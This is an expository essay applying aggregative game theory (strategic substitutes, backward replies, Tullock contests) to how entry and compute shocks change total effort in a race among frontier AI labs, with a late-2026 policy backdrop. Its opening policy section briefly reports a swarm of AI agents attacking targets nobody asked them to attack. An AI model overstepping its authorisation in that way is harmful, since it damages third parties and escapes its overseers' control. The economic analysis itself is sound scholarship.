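# Entry, shocks and total effort in AI races: aggregative games with strategic substitutes

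## The question and the concepts it needs

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are competing to build the most capable AI systems. If another developer joins them at the frontier, does the field as a whole race harder? What if nobody joins, but one of the existing labs finds a cheaper source of compute, the chips, data centres and electricity used to develop AI?

The answer to both questions depends on how the other labs respond when somebody has a new reason to do more. A newcomer lowers everyone else's chance of coming first, so some labs may decide that the prize no longer justifies so much spending. If they cut back by more than the newcomer adds, the field slows down. Economists often cannot tell which effect is larger from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. But they have found conditions that determine which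 is larger in a broad family of games called aggregative games.

### The policy setting in late 2026

Both questions now matter in practice. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), urged AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to help build their successors, which had sped up progress drastically since about the summer, and that a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Anthropic immediately committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. The rest of the plan requires companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and their governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

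The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that leaders of rival companies soon voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the firms already at the top. Their warning bears on the first question because a rule that keeps newcomers out changes the number of competitors.

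So far, the US government has obtained a promise about safety controls. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", which President Trump called "morally binding". The first deadlines came in December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company will form a safety team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and none of those with deadlines limits how fast the companies develop AI. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) analyses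 the Accord using a model in which labs compete for a prize and share the risk of catastrophe. Gan concludes that the audits may lower risk by prompting more safety work but will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from speeding up.

Proposals that do concern speed have come mostly from the labs. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) listed speed limits among five principles for legislation. The same month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers jointly adopt limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a stated milestone. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026),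 which published the company's own perplexity curve and noted drawbacks to basing a limit on it. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim 2026) points out that Anthropic's models cut text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's do, so a naive comparison of perplexity per piece would place Anthropic much closer to any fixed limit.

All these proposals rest on a guess about how rivals react. One obstacle to pacing, according to Fudenberg and Koh, is that each firm may fear that a rival will press ahead if the firm slows down. Amodei's November essay makes a guess about the opposite case, in which a lab pulls in front. Amodei writes that being the leading company gives Anthropic more influence over safety practice elsewhere, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Whether such guesses are right depends on what the rivals stand to gain from each further unit of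 work, and reasoning about that requires a few definitions.

### Effort, payoff and equilibrium

A lab's *effort*, written s, is what it puts into advancing capability, such as money, compute or a share of its research capacity. In Gan's model, effort is the share of compute that a lab gives to capability research, and the rest goes to customers and safety research.

Effort is an input to progress and should be distinguished from it. Gan's model covers the period from when AI automates machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, with half of compute going to capability research, this period lasts 18 months. Halving the research share lengthens it only to about 22 months, partly because the supply of compute keeps growing, so a slower lab has more compute when it reaches each later stage. Pachocki's proposed limits apply to what a model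 can do, so they would restrain effort only indirectly.

A lab's *payoff* is a number that measures how good the outcome is by the lab's own standards. It is usually the value of what the lab wins, multiplied by its chance of winning, minus the cost of its effort. The lab's *best reply* is the effort that gives it the highest payoff, given what its rivals do.

A small invented case makes this concrete. Two labs sell capability to the same customers. Each unit of effort yields one unit to sell, each unit sells for 15 minus the two labs' total effort, and each unit costs 3 to produce. Lab 1's payoff is then

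s₁ × (15 − s₁ − s₂) − 3s₁.

If lab 2 puts in 4 units, this comes to s₁ × (8 − s₁), which is largest at s₁ = 4, where lab 1 earns 16. At 3 or 5 units it would earn 15. So 4 is lab 1's best reply to 4 and, by symmetry, lab 2's best reply to 4. Efforts that are all best replies to one another form a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no lab can do better by changing its own effort alone. Efforts of 6 and 6 are not an equilibrium, because the best reply to 6 is 3.

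An equilibrium can leave every player worse off than another outcome would. If both labs cut back to 3 units, each would earn 18 instead of 16, but either could then gain by raising its effort again. This is why a pledge of restraint is hard to sustain if nobody enforces it.

*Comparative statics* compares the equilibrium before and after a change in something outside the labs' control, such as the cost of compute or the number of labs. It does not describe the months of adjustment in between, when labs may overshoot or misread one another. The exact numbers often can't be calculated, because nobody knows the true payoffs of OpenAI or Google. The useful results therefore give conditions under which effort must rise, or must fall, whatever the exact numbers are.

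### Substitutes and complements

In the invented case, lab 1's best reply is 6 − s₂/2. When lab 2 adds one unit, lab 1's best reply falls by half a unit, because lab 2's extra output lowers what customers will pay for lab 1's. Efforts are *strategic substitutes* when a lab's best reply falls as its rivals do more.

In a second example, two labs publish their findings, and each lab's researchers get more done when they can build on the other's discoveries. Lab 1's payoff is s₁ × (4 + s₂) − s₁², where s₁² is a cost that rises steeply with effort. Its best reply is now 2 + s₂/2. The two labs again settle at 4 units each, but if lab 2 raises its effort to 6 for some reason of its own, lab 1's best reply rises to 5. Efforts are *strategic complements* when a lab's best reply rises as its rivals do more.

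The two games have the same equilibrium, but the labs respond to each other's effort in opposite ways, so an observer who saw only that each lab chose 4 units could not tell which game they were playing. The terms "substitutes" and "complements" also do not describe how hostile the labs are. Fierce competitors can have efforts that are substitutes, as the two labs selling to the same customers do.

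Everyday talk of a race usually assumes that efforts are complements, so that one side must push harder because the other does. The fear that Fudenberg and Koh describe is harder to classify. If "press ahead" means that the rival speeds up when the first lab slows down, the fear assumes substitutes. But it may mean only that the rival keeps its old speed and takes the lead, in which case its effort does not respond at all. In Gan's calibrated model, when one lab adopts the slower pace that would be best for all of them jointly, its rivals slow down too, though only part of the way, as they would if efforts were complements. Gan warns that this response depends on how the prize is structured and need not reinforce restraint. An argument for or against slowing down alone therefore depends on a property of payoffs that the people making it seldom state.

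### The aggregate and the Tullock contest

With ten labs instead of two, each lab has nine rivals to keep track of instead of one, and a change at any lab can set off responses at all the others, then responses to those responses. Modeling the race as an *aggregative game* simplifies this. In *Aggregate Comparative Statics*, Daron Acemoglu and Martin Jensen define such a game as one in which each player's payoff depends only on the player's own actions and on an aggregate of everyone's actions. The *aggregate*, written Q, is a single number, such as a sum or a product. Here it will mostly be the sum of all labs' efforts.

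When Q is the sum of efforts, the restriction rules nothing out for two labs, because a lab that knows the total and its own effort also knows its rival's. With three or more labs, it means that the others' efforts can matter to a lab only through their total. An American company that would ignore extra effort by a domestic competitor but respond to the same extra effort by a Chinese one is not playing an aggregative game, at least not one with a plain sum as its aggregate.

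The running example is the *Tullock contest*, which takes its name from the economist Gordon Tullock. Several labs compete for one prize, and each lab's chance of winning equals its share of total effort. If lab i puts in effort xᵢ and all labs together put in Q, its chance is

xᵢ/Q.

With efforts of 2, 3 and 5, total effort Q is 10 and the labs' chances of winning are 20, 30 and 50 percent. If a fourth lab enters with an effort of 5 and the others don't change theirs, Q rises to 15 and the first lab's chance drops to about 13 percent. The first lab does not need to know who caused the drop, because its payoff, the value of the prize times xᵢ/Q less the cost of xᵢ, depends only on its own effort and Q.

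The contest is a natural first model of an AI race because it rewards relative effort and leaves room for luck, so the lab that spends most is the most likely to win but not certain to. It omits a good deal, including how the race unfolds over time and the possibility of a catastrophe that ruins the prize for everyone. A lab's best reply rises with its rivals' effort while that effort is small and falls once it is large, so the contest fits neither of the labels above, and theorems that assume substitutes do not in general apply to it.

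Acemoglu and Jensen study two classes of aggregative games: those with strategic substitutes, and those they call "nice", in which payoffs are continuous and concave in a player's own strategy. Concavity means that each further unit of effort adds no more to the payoff than the one before. For both classes, they look for conditions under which a *positive shock* moves the aggregate in a definite direction. A positive shock is a change that raises the payoff from additional effort for one or more players, such as cheaper compute at one lab.

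### Four quantities that can move apart

"Does the field race harder?" can refer to at least four things: total effort, the effort of one particular lab, the combined effort of that lab's rivals, or the risk of catastrophe. The first invented case, with two labs selling to the same customers, shows how these can move in different directions. The table gives the equilibrium efforts at the start, after an identical third lab joins, and after lab 1 alone gets free compute, which cuts its cost per unit from 3 to 0.

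| | Lab 1 | Lab 2 | Lab 3 | Lab 1's rivals combined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 | 4 | – | 4 | 8 |
| A third lab joins | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Lab 1 gets free compute | 6 | 3 | – | 3 | 9 |

Both changes raise total effort from 8 to 9. When the third lab joins, each of the original labs does less but faces more effort from its rivals. When lab 1's compute becomes free, lab 1 raises its effort from 4 to 6 and lab 2 does less. A manager at lab 2 could truthfully report that competition has intensified and that the lab has cut its research budget, but a reader couldn't tell from either statement whether total effort had risen or fallen. These results depend on the straight-line prices in the example, and other payoffs can give different results.

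Catastrophe risk is less directly related to total effort, because it depends on what the effort leads to. Models of it usually start from the *hazard*, the rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. In Gan's illustration, a hazard of 1 percent a month gives a probability of catastrophe of about 11 percent over a year.

Total effort alone does not determine the hazard. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on how far the most capable system is ahead of a safety threshold, and the second-place lab's effort adds nothing to it directly. Suppose that the efforts in the table set the speed at which each lab's capability advances, and that all the labs start level. The third lab's arrival then slows the frontier from 4 to 3, while free compute at lab 1 speeds it up from 4 to 6. Total effort is 9 in both cases, but risk falls in the first and rises in the second.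 In Gan's model, if each lab's frontier carries a fixed hazard of its own, adding labs can lower the share of compute that each gives to research, yet total risk still rises in the calibrated cases. The hazard therefore depends largely on whether only the most capable system could do the damage or whether any lab near the frontier could.

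## Why substitutes leave the direction of change open, and what an aggregate restores

When two labs sold capability to the same customers, free compute at lab 1 raised total effort from 8 to 9, even though lab 2 cut back. The definition of strategic substitutes does not guarantee that total effort rises, because it does not limit how far each rival cuts back or how many do so at once. Strategic complements do not have this problem.

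### Complements reinforce the first push

In the earlier example of two labs that build on each other's published findings, each lab's best reply is 2 units plus half the other's effort, and both settle at 4. Suppose lab 1 finds a better way to use what it reads, which raises its best reply by one unit whatever lab 2 does. Lab 1 moves from 4 to 5. Lab 2 then has more to build on and moves to 4.5, which takes lab 1 to 5.25 and lab 2 to about 4.6. The steps keep shrinking until the labs settle at 5⅓ and 4⅔. Neither lab has a reason to reduce its effort at any step, and total effort rises by 2, twice the initial increase in lab 1's best reply.

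Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, proved a general version of this result, building on earlier work by Donald Topkis and Xavier Vives. It requires that a lab's gain from further effort not fall when its rivals do more or when some outside parameter, such as the value of the prize, rises. When the parameter rises, the largest and the smallest equilibrium then each rise or stay the same. Payoffs need not be smooth or concave.

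The proof uses the set of effort combinations in which each lab's best reply is at least as high as its current effort. By Tarski's fixed-point theorem, this set has a highest member, which is the largest equilibrium. When the parameter rises, best replies rise too, so the set keeps all its members and may gain new ones. Its highest member therefore cannot fall. A mirror-image argument covers the smallest equilibrium.

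The result applies only to the largest and smallest equilibria because games of complements often have several. If each lab races hard only when the others do, a slow race and a fast race can both be equilibria, and a positive shock may lower effort in a third equilibrium between them. This exception probably matters little. According to *Strategic complementarity in games* (Vives and Vravosinos, 2024), equilibria that fall after a positive shock are unstable, and if players start from any equilibrium and keep adjusting to one another after the shock, their actions end up at least as high as they began.

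Whether a game has complements can depend on how one measures the players' actions. Milgrom and Roberts model an arms race that has complements when a country's action is the stock of weapons it holds in each period, but not when its action is the number of weapons it adds. Changing how actions are measured also lets the theorem apply to some games of substitutes.

### Reversing one lab's scale

Suppose there are two labs whose efforts are strategic substitutes, and define lab 2's restraint as the negative of its effort. Lab 1's effort and lab 2's restraint each rise in response to the other, so the game has complements on these scales and the theorem applies. Free compute gives lab 1 a reason to do more, so lab 1's effort and lab 2's restraint must both rise. In the invented case, lab 1's effort rose from 4 to 6 and lab 2's effort fell from 4 to 3.

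This method gives the direction of each lab's effort but not of total effort, because one lab's effort rises and the other's falls. It also does not give a direction for either lab when a shock favours both. Cheaper compute for everyone, for example, makes effort more attractive to lab 1 and restraint less attractive to lab 2. On the new scales, the shock therefore pushes the labs in opposite directions, and the theorem does not apply.

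*Monotone Comparative Statics for Games With Strategic Substitutes* (Roy and Sabarwal, 2010) shows what can happen when two competing firms share a subsidy unequally. In the invented case, both labs start at 4 units of effort and pay 3 for each unit. A government then cuts the labs' unit costs by a combined 3. If lab 1 gets 60 percent of the subsidy, the labs settle at 4.8 and 4.2. If lab 1 gets 80 percent, they settle at 5.4 and 3.6, so lab 2 reduces its effort even though its own costs have fallen. Neither lab reduces its effort as long as neither gets more than two thirds of the subsidy. Total effort is 9 under every split, but that is a feature of the straight-line prices in this example.

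### Three labs

Reversing scales stops working when three labs all respond to one another. If only lab 2's scale is reversed, labs 1 and 3 are still substitutes. Reversing lab 3's scale as well fixes that, but then more restraint at lab 2 means less at lab 3. Any choice of scales leaves at least two labs with both scales reversed or both unreversed, and those two labs are still substitutes.

Neary (2026), in *When are complements and substitutes dual?*, proves the general rule that reversal turns substitutes into complements if and only if the players can be split into two groups, with each player responding only to members of the other group. Such a split exists if and only if no closed loop of links has an odd number of players. Three labs that all respond to one another form an odd loop, so reversal fails for them. Neary's proof covers games with two actions, but reversal also works for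 any actions that can be ranked from low to high.

In a numerical example, Lab 1 raises its effort by 1 unit and does not react further. Labs 2 and 3 each cut their effort by 0.7 units for every extra unit they respond to. The change in total effort depends on which labs they respond to, and the table gives the changes in effort under different assumptions.

| Who responds to whom | Lab 1 | Lab 2 | Lab 3 | Total |
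|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs 2 and 3 respond only to lab 1 | +1 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.40 |
| Labs 2 and 3 each respond to the sum of all others | +1 | −0.41 | −0.41 | +0.18 |
| Lab 2 responds to lab 1, and lab 3 only to lab 2 | +1 | −0.70 | +0.49 | +0.79 |

If both rivals watch only lab 1, each cuts its effort by 0.7 and total effort falls. If lab 3 instead watches only lab 2, perhaps because they compete for the same customers, it responds to lab 2's cut by raising its own effort by 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

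When each rival responds to everybody else's total, one rival's cut gives the other less reason to cut. Each first cuts 0.7, but because the other has done the same, the effort it faces has grown by only 0.3, which justifies a cut of only 0.21. If both cut only 0.21, the effort each faces has grown by 0.79, which justifies a larger cut again. The swings shrink, and each cut settles at c, where c = 0.7 × (1 − c), or about 0.41.

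*Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (2025) shows more generally that one can find the equilibrium of a linear game on a network by adding up the first push, the replies to it, the replies to those replies, and so on along every link. When labs 2 and 3 respond to everybody, the successive changes in total effort are 1 − 1.4 + 0.98 − 0.69 and so on, which add up to 0.18. When they watch only lab 1, the series stops after −1.4 because nobody replies to their cuts, so the total is −0.4.

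Two of the patterns in the table contain no odd loop, so reversal correctly predicts which way each lab moves in them. But total effort falls by 0.40 when both rivals watch lab 1 and rises by 0.79 when lab 3 watches lab 2, so knowing each lab's direction is not enough to know whether total effort will rise or fall.

An odd loop can even leave a game without a stable outcome. Suppose each of three labs either races or holds back. Lab 2 wants to do the opposite of lab 1, lab 3 the opposite of lab 2, and lab 1 the opposite of lab 3. If lab 1 races, lab 2 holds back and lab 3 races, so lab 1 would rather hold back. If lab 1 holds back, lab 2 races and lab 3 holds back, so lab 1 would rather race. Neary shows that one can construct a game of this kind on any network with an odd loop, so that no combination of definite actions is an equilibrium.

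### Signed results without an aggregate

Strategic substitutes alone guarantee that a positive shock does not lower every lab's effort, because if every lab cut back, each would face less effort from its rivals and have reason to do more. Roy and Sabarwal attribute this observation to earlier work by Villas-Boas. But total effort can still fall, as in the case where both rivals respond only to lab 1's effort.

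Roy and Sabarwal give a condition under which every lab does at least as much as before. A shock that favours every lab raises each lab's effort directly, but lowers it indirectly because rivals are doing more too. The condition compares these effects using two rounds of best replies. In the first round, each lab responds to the shock as if its rivals' efforts were unchanged. In the second, each lab responds to its rivals' first-round efforts. If no lab's second-round effort is below its original effort, there is a new equilibrium in which no lab does less. This is because best replies to any efforts between the original and first-round levels stay within that range, so if best replies are continuous, the range must contain an equilibrium.

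If the shared subsidy is split 60–40, lab 1 would raise its effort from 4 to 4.9 and lab 2 from 4 to 4.6 if the other's effort stayed at 4. Their best replies to those higher efforts are 4.6 and 4.15, both above 4, so the test guarantees that neither lab cuts back. With an 80–20 split, lab 2's second-round reply is 3.7, which is below 4, so the test no longer guarantees this.

For smooth payoffs, the test becomes a formula that one can check without solving for the new equilibrium. Roy and Sabarwal apply it to a three-player tournament in which each player's effort is their probability of success. The whole reward goes to one successful player, chosen with equal probability if several succeed. Costs grow with the square of effort and may differ between players. Raising the reward makes all three try harder if none was already certain to succeed, and the result extends to any number of players.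 This gives some support to the common intuition that a bigger prize intensifies a race, even when one contestant's effort discourages the others.

The test is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose each of three labs cuts its effort by 0.7 for every unit of effort its rivals add, and a common shock raises every lab's best reply by 1. Each lab would raise its effort by 1 if its rivals stayed put, but if both rivals had also raised theirs by 1, its best reply would change by 1 − 1.4 = −0.4. The test therefore fails, yet each lab's effort is about 0.42 higher in the new equilibrium. The test is also no help when a shock hits only one lab, because the other labs have a reason to cut back and none to do more.

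*Monotone Comparative Statics and Bounds on Strategic Influence* (2023) replaces the assumption of complements with a limit on how strongly players' actions affect one another's behaviour. Monaco and Sabarwal, in *Monotone Comparative Statics in Games with both Strategic Complements and Strategic Substitutes*, give conditions under which equilibria rise in games that mix the two.

The method for complements also fails to carry over for a deeper reason. It follows the largest and smallest equilibria, but when a game with substitutes has several equilibria, none is the largest or smallest, because some labs do more and others do less in one equilibrium than in another. If every lab did at least as much in equilibrium A as in equilibrium B, every lab would face at least as much rival effort in A, so its best reply would be no higher than in B, and A and B would have to be the same.

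Equilibrium totals, however, are ordinary numbers, so they can always be ranked, and this is a large part of what an aggregate restores. In *Aggregate Comparative Statics*, Acemoglu and Jensen obtain results for games of substitutes without assuming smooth or concave payoffs, and they point out that games without an aggregate need much more restrictive assumptions. They replace all the separate best replies with a single equation and use it to show how the smallest and largest equilibrium totals change.

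### The backward reply

A lab's *backward reply* is its best reply to the total effort, including its own, rather than to its rivals' efforts alone. Acemoglu and Jensen trace the idea to Reinhard Selten, who introduced it in 1970 under the German name *Einpassungsfunktion*, roughly "fitting-in function".

To see how it works, return to the two labs selling to the same customers, each with a best reply of 6 minus half its rival's effort. Suppose that total effort were 10. If a lab's own part of this is s, its rival must be contributing 10 − s. The lab is content with s only if s is its best reply to that, so

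s = 6 − (10 − s)/2,

which gives s = 2. The answer checks out: if the rival puts in 8, the best reply is 2, and the total is 10.

Cornes and Hartley (2001), in *Disguised Aggregative Games*, call the backward reply the replacement function. It is the amount of effort that, if removed from the total, the lab would exactly replace when responding to what is left.

Two labs that each want to contribute 2 do not produce a total of 10, so 10 is not an equilibrium. Repeating the calculation for an arbitrary total Q gives a backward reply of 12 − Q for each lab. The total is consistent with what the labs want to do when the backward replies add up to it:

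(12 − Q) + (12 − Q) = Q,

so Q = 8. Such a value, which comes out of the calculation unchanged, is a *fixed point*. With a third identical lab, the left-hand side becomes 36 − 3Q and the total is 9. If lab 1 instead gets free compute, its backward reply becomes 15 − Q, and the total is again 9. These are the totals that the earlier table gave, but each now comes from one equation in one unknown. Ordinary best replies require one equation per lab.

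A lab's backward reply may include several efforts consistent with a given total, or none. Selten showed that there is at most one such effort if the slope of the lab's best reply is always greater than −1, meaning that the lab never cuts by a full unit or more when its rivals add one. Extra rival effort then raises the total even after the lab's own cut, so each total corresponds to only one level of rival effort. Vives and Vravosinos report that when best replies also fall as rivals do more, the game has exactly one equilibrium.

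Backward replies are useful even without that restriction on the slope. Novshek (1984), in *On the Existence of Cournot Equilibrium*, used them to study firms that choose how much of the same good to sell. Novshek assumed that each firm's marginal revenue, the revenue from one more unit, falls as the other firms sell more. The firms could differ in their costs and could have economies of scale.

The proof works like a search. It starts with a total so large that no firm wants to sell anything, then lowers the total gradually, assigning each firm an output consistent with the current total. When a new, higher consistent output appears for some firm, the firm moves up to it, provided that the sum of outputs still does not exceed the total. If a firm's path of consistent outputs ends before the outputs add up to the total, the search reverses and the total rises. That firm's output then rises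 with the total, while the other firms retrace their earlier paths. Eventually the outputs add up to the total, which gives an equilibrium.

An aggregate also rules out the endless cycle among three labs that each do the opposite of their neighbour. If each lab instead responds to how many others are racing, and wants to race only when nobody else does, then it is an equilibrium for one lab to race and two to hold back.

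### What the total does when replies are linear

The method gives a general formula when best replies are straight lines. Let lab i's best reply be

sᵢ = aᵢ − bᵢ(Q − sᵢ),

where aᵢ is what the lab would do without rivals and bᵢ is how much it cuts per unit of their effort. A positive shock to the lab raises aᵢ. Solving for sᵢ gives the backward reply:

sᵢ = (aᵢ − bᵢQ)/(1 − bᵢ).

If bᵢ is 0.7, the lab cuts its effort by 0.7 for each unit its rivals add, but its backward reply falls by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, for each unit the total rises. The second figure is larger because rivals must add about 3.3 units for the total to rise by 1 after the lab's own cut of 2.3.

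Adding up the backward replies of all labs and setting the sum equal to Q gives

Q = [Σ aᵢ/(1 − bᵢ)] / [1 + Σ bᵢ/(1 − bᵢ)],

where Σ means the sum over all labs. If every bᵢ lies between 0 and 1, every 1 − bᵢ is positive. Raising any aᵢ then increases the top of the fraction and leaves the bottom alone, so total effort rises, whichever lab receives the shock and however many rivals it has.

The formula also gives the size of the rise. If aᵢ goes up by one unit, Q goes up by

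1 / [1 + (1 − bᵢ)Rᵢ],

where Rᵢ is the sum of bⱼ/(1 − bⱼ) over lab i's rivals. This lies between 0 and 1, so the rivals' cuts can absorb part of the push but never all of it. In the three-lab example, lab 1 does not react, so b₁ is 0, and R₁ is 0.7/0.3 for each of two rivals, or about 4.7. The total rises by 1/5.7, which is the 0.18 in the table. With nine such rivals instead of two it would still rise, by about 0.05. If all nine watched only lab 1, it would fall by 5.3.

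A rise of 0.05 from a push of 1 is so small that modest errors in the model could hide or reverse it. The labs might also never reach the new equilibrium if they all revised their plans at the same moment, because with nine rivals each round of cuts would overshoot by more than the last. They would reach it if they adjusted gradually. The formula also holds only if every lab stays active. A lab puts in nothing if aᵢ is less than bᵢQ, and a small improvement in its prospects may not change that, so in general the total rises or stays the same.

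The bound on bᵢ also matters. If labs 2 and 3 each cut their effort by 1.2 units for each unit increase in the other labs' combined effort, an extra unit from lab 1 lowers the total by 0.09. That equilibrium is fragile, since labs 2 and 3 would each overreact to any small change by the other, but it shows that an aggregate alone does not determine whether total effort rises or falls.

### Share functions

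Cornes and Hartley also divide the backward reply by Q to get the lab's share of total effort. For each of the two labs in the invented case, this *share function* is (12 − Q)/Q. It equals 1 at a total of 6, because a lab on its own would choose 6. It falls to 1/2 at 8 and to zero at 12, where the lab drops out. In equilibrium the shares of all labs must add up to 1, so total effort is 8 with two such labs and 9 with three, when each lab's share is 1/3.

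Dividing by Q leaves the equilibrium totals unchanged, and Acemoglu and Jensen note that it would not simplify their own proofs. It helps most when best replies rise at first and fall later, as in the Tullock contest, because a lab's share can then fall throughout even if its backward reply rises with the total over some range. Cornes and Hartley (2005), in *The Geometry of Aggregative Games*, show that, when best replies contain no gaps, two conditions ensure that a lab's share function falls wherever it is positive. The lab must have at most one consistent effort for each total, and there must be at most one total at which it would contribute any given share. If these conditions hold for every lab, and the shares add up to more than one at some small total, then they add up to exactly one at a single total, so the equilibrium is unique whether or not efforts are strategic substitutes.

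The aggregate need not be a plain sum, but for the method to work, a lab must be able to find its best reply from its own effort and the aggregate alone. The 2001 paper by Cornes and Hartley gives an example of a summary of players' actions that fails this requirement. It adds the product of the first two players' actions to the square of the third's. The effect of player 1's action on this number depends on player 2's action, so player 1 needs to know that action separately. Under mild conditions, the summaries that work are those that transform each player's action on its own, add up the results and, if desired, rescale the sum. A model in which some labs' compute counts for more than others' can therefore still be an aggregative game, as long as the weights are the same from every lab's point of view.

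## What the substitutes theorems say about entry and shocks

When best replies are straight lines and no lab cuts back by as much as its rivals add, a positive shock to any lab raises total effort. Often, though, an analyst knows only that each lab does less when the others do more, not how much less. In the first half of *Aggregate Comparative Statics*, Acemoglu and Jensen assume only this. They can still determine which way a positive shock moves the effort of the lab that receives it and the combined effort of its rivals, but not whether total effort rises or falls.

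### The condition

The theorems allow any aggregate of the form

g(s) = H(h₁(s₁) + h₂(s₂) + … + hₙ(sₙ)),

where H and each h are strictly increasing functions. Economists call this form *additively separable*. The plain sum Q is the simplest case. A product of efforts also fits, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. In terms of the aggregate, a lab's payoff is Πᵢ(sᵢ, Q), its *reduced payoff*.

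Efforts are substitutes if a lab gains no more from raising its own effort when its rivals do more. With a plain sum and smooth payoffs, this becomes a condition on second derivatives. One more unit of effort changes a lab's payoff directly, at a rate D₁Πᵢ, and also by raising the total, at a rate D₂Πᵢ. When a rival adds a unit, Q rises and both of these rates change. The condition is that together they do not go up:

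D₁₂Πᵢ + D₂₂Πᵢ ≤ 0.

For the two labs that sell capability to the same customers, the reduced payoff is s × (15 − Q) − 3s. The left-hand side is −1 + 0, so the condition holds. With a general price function P(Q), the left-hand side is P′(Q) + sP″(Q). A lab's costs do not appear in it, so the theorems cover labs with large fixed costs, or with costs per unit that fall as they grow, as long as the price function satisfies the condition.

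In the Tullock contest with a prize worth V, the first term is −V/Q², which is always negative, and the second is 2Vs/Q³. Their sum is positive for any lab that supplies more than half of total effort, so the sign of the first term alone doesn't show that efforts are substitutes.

Acemoglu and Jensen do not assume that payoffs are smooth or concave, or that the game has only one equilibrium. Effort can come in lumps, such as whole data centres. It can also have several parts, as when a lab chooses both how much to sell and how much to invest in cutting its costs. They do assume that each lab's effort has an upper limit and that its payoff varies continuously with rivals' efforts. The second assumption excludes a prize that goes with certainty to whichever lab makes the most effort, since a lab's payoff would drop abruptly when a rival overtook it.

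### Existence, and why the theorems track two equilibria

Theorem 1 guarantees that at least one equilibrium in definite efforts exists and that, if there are several, one has the smallest total effort and one the largest.

There are often several equilibria when labs respond steeply to their rivals' effort. Suppose that each lab's best reply is 1 minus 1.2 times its rivals' effort, or zero if that is negative. With two such labs, there is an equilibrium in which each puts in about 0.455, for a total of 0.909, and another in which one puts in 1 and the other nothing, for a total of 1. The total could therefore fall from 1 to 0.909 with no change in costs, prizes or the number of labs, if the labs switched equilibria. No theorem can give the direction of change between two arbitrarily chosen equilibria.

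The remaining theorems instead compare the smallest equilibrium totals before and after a change, and likewise the largest. If both rise, the range of possible totals has moved up, but the actual total may still fall if the labs move from a high equilibrium in the old range to a low one in the new range. If the equilibrium is unique, the smallest and largest totals are the same, so this cannot happen. The comparison also holds for large changes, including those that eliminate an extreme equilibrium and make the total jump.

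### Outside effort and new entrants

Theorem 2 covers what Acemoglu and Jensen call a shock that hits the aggregator, meaning a change that enters every lab's payoff exactly as extra effort by somebody else would. Such a shock lowers the smallest and largest equilibrium totals of the labs' own efforts, or leaves them unchanged.

Suppose a government runs its own AI programme and supplies 3 units of capability to the customers the two labs compete for. The price is now 15 − 3 − Q, and each lab cuts its effort from 4 to 3. The labs' combined effort falls from 8 to 6, as the theorem requires. Total capability on the market, including the government's 3 units, rises from 8 to 9, but the theorem does not cover that total.

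The same theorem applies to a shared good. Suppose labs give money to a common pool of safety research, and any lab that became richer would keep at least part of the extra money for other uses. Contributions are then substitutes, so if a government adds to the pool, the labs' combined contributions fall or stay the same.

The proof uses each lab's backward reply, the effort consistent with a given total Q. In the original game with two labs, these replies add up to 24 − 2Q, which equals Q at 8. A lab cares only about the amount of effort around it, not the source. With 3 units of outside effort, the labs therefore choose the same efforts when their own total is Q as they previously chose at Q + 3. This shifts the curve of summed backward replies 3 units to the left, to 24 − 2(Q + 3), which equals Q at 6.

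This is easy to see when the curve slopes down. With steep replies, the curve can have several branches, some of which slope up. Acemoglu and Jensen handle this case with Novshek's search, which works down from a very large total. Because efforts are substitutes, the search can follow a path on which each lab's effort only rises as the total falls, and it stops at the largest equilibrium. If the curve slopes up there, it must rise faster than the total. If it rose more slowly, the search would already have reached that branch at a higher total and stopped at a larger equilibrium.

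Sliding the curve to the left lowers the crossing point. The labs' combined effort falls by less than the outside effort adds if the curve slopes down, and by more if it slopes up. In either case, the slide cannot create an equilibrium above the old largest one, so any jump is downward. A mirror-image search, starting from a very small total, covers the smallest equilibrium.

Theorem 3 follows almost immediately. To the existing labs, a newcomer's effort is outside effort that used to be zero. Entry therefore lowers the smallest and largest combined efforts of the existing labs, or leaves them unchanged. In the running example, a third identical lab put in 3 units when it joined, and the combined effort of the original two fell from 8 to 6, just as it did when the government supplied the 3 units.

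The theorem covers only the combined effort of the labs already in the race, so one of them may do more after a newcomer arrives if another cuts back sharply.

### A shock to one lab

Theorem 4 covers a positive shock to one lab, such as cheaper compute that only lab 1 can use. Lab 1's smallest and largest equilibrium efforts rise or stay the same, and the combined effort of its rivals in those equilibria falls or stays the same. The theorem holds for any number of rivals.

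Reversing one lab's scale proves this for two labs but fails for three that all respond to one another. The aggregate makes reversal work again because it lets one treat lab 1's rivals as a single block, which leaves only two players. With lab 1's effort held fixed at any level, the rivals face it as outside effort, so by Theorem 2 their combined effort is lower when that level is higher.

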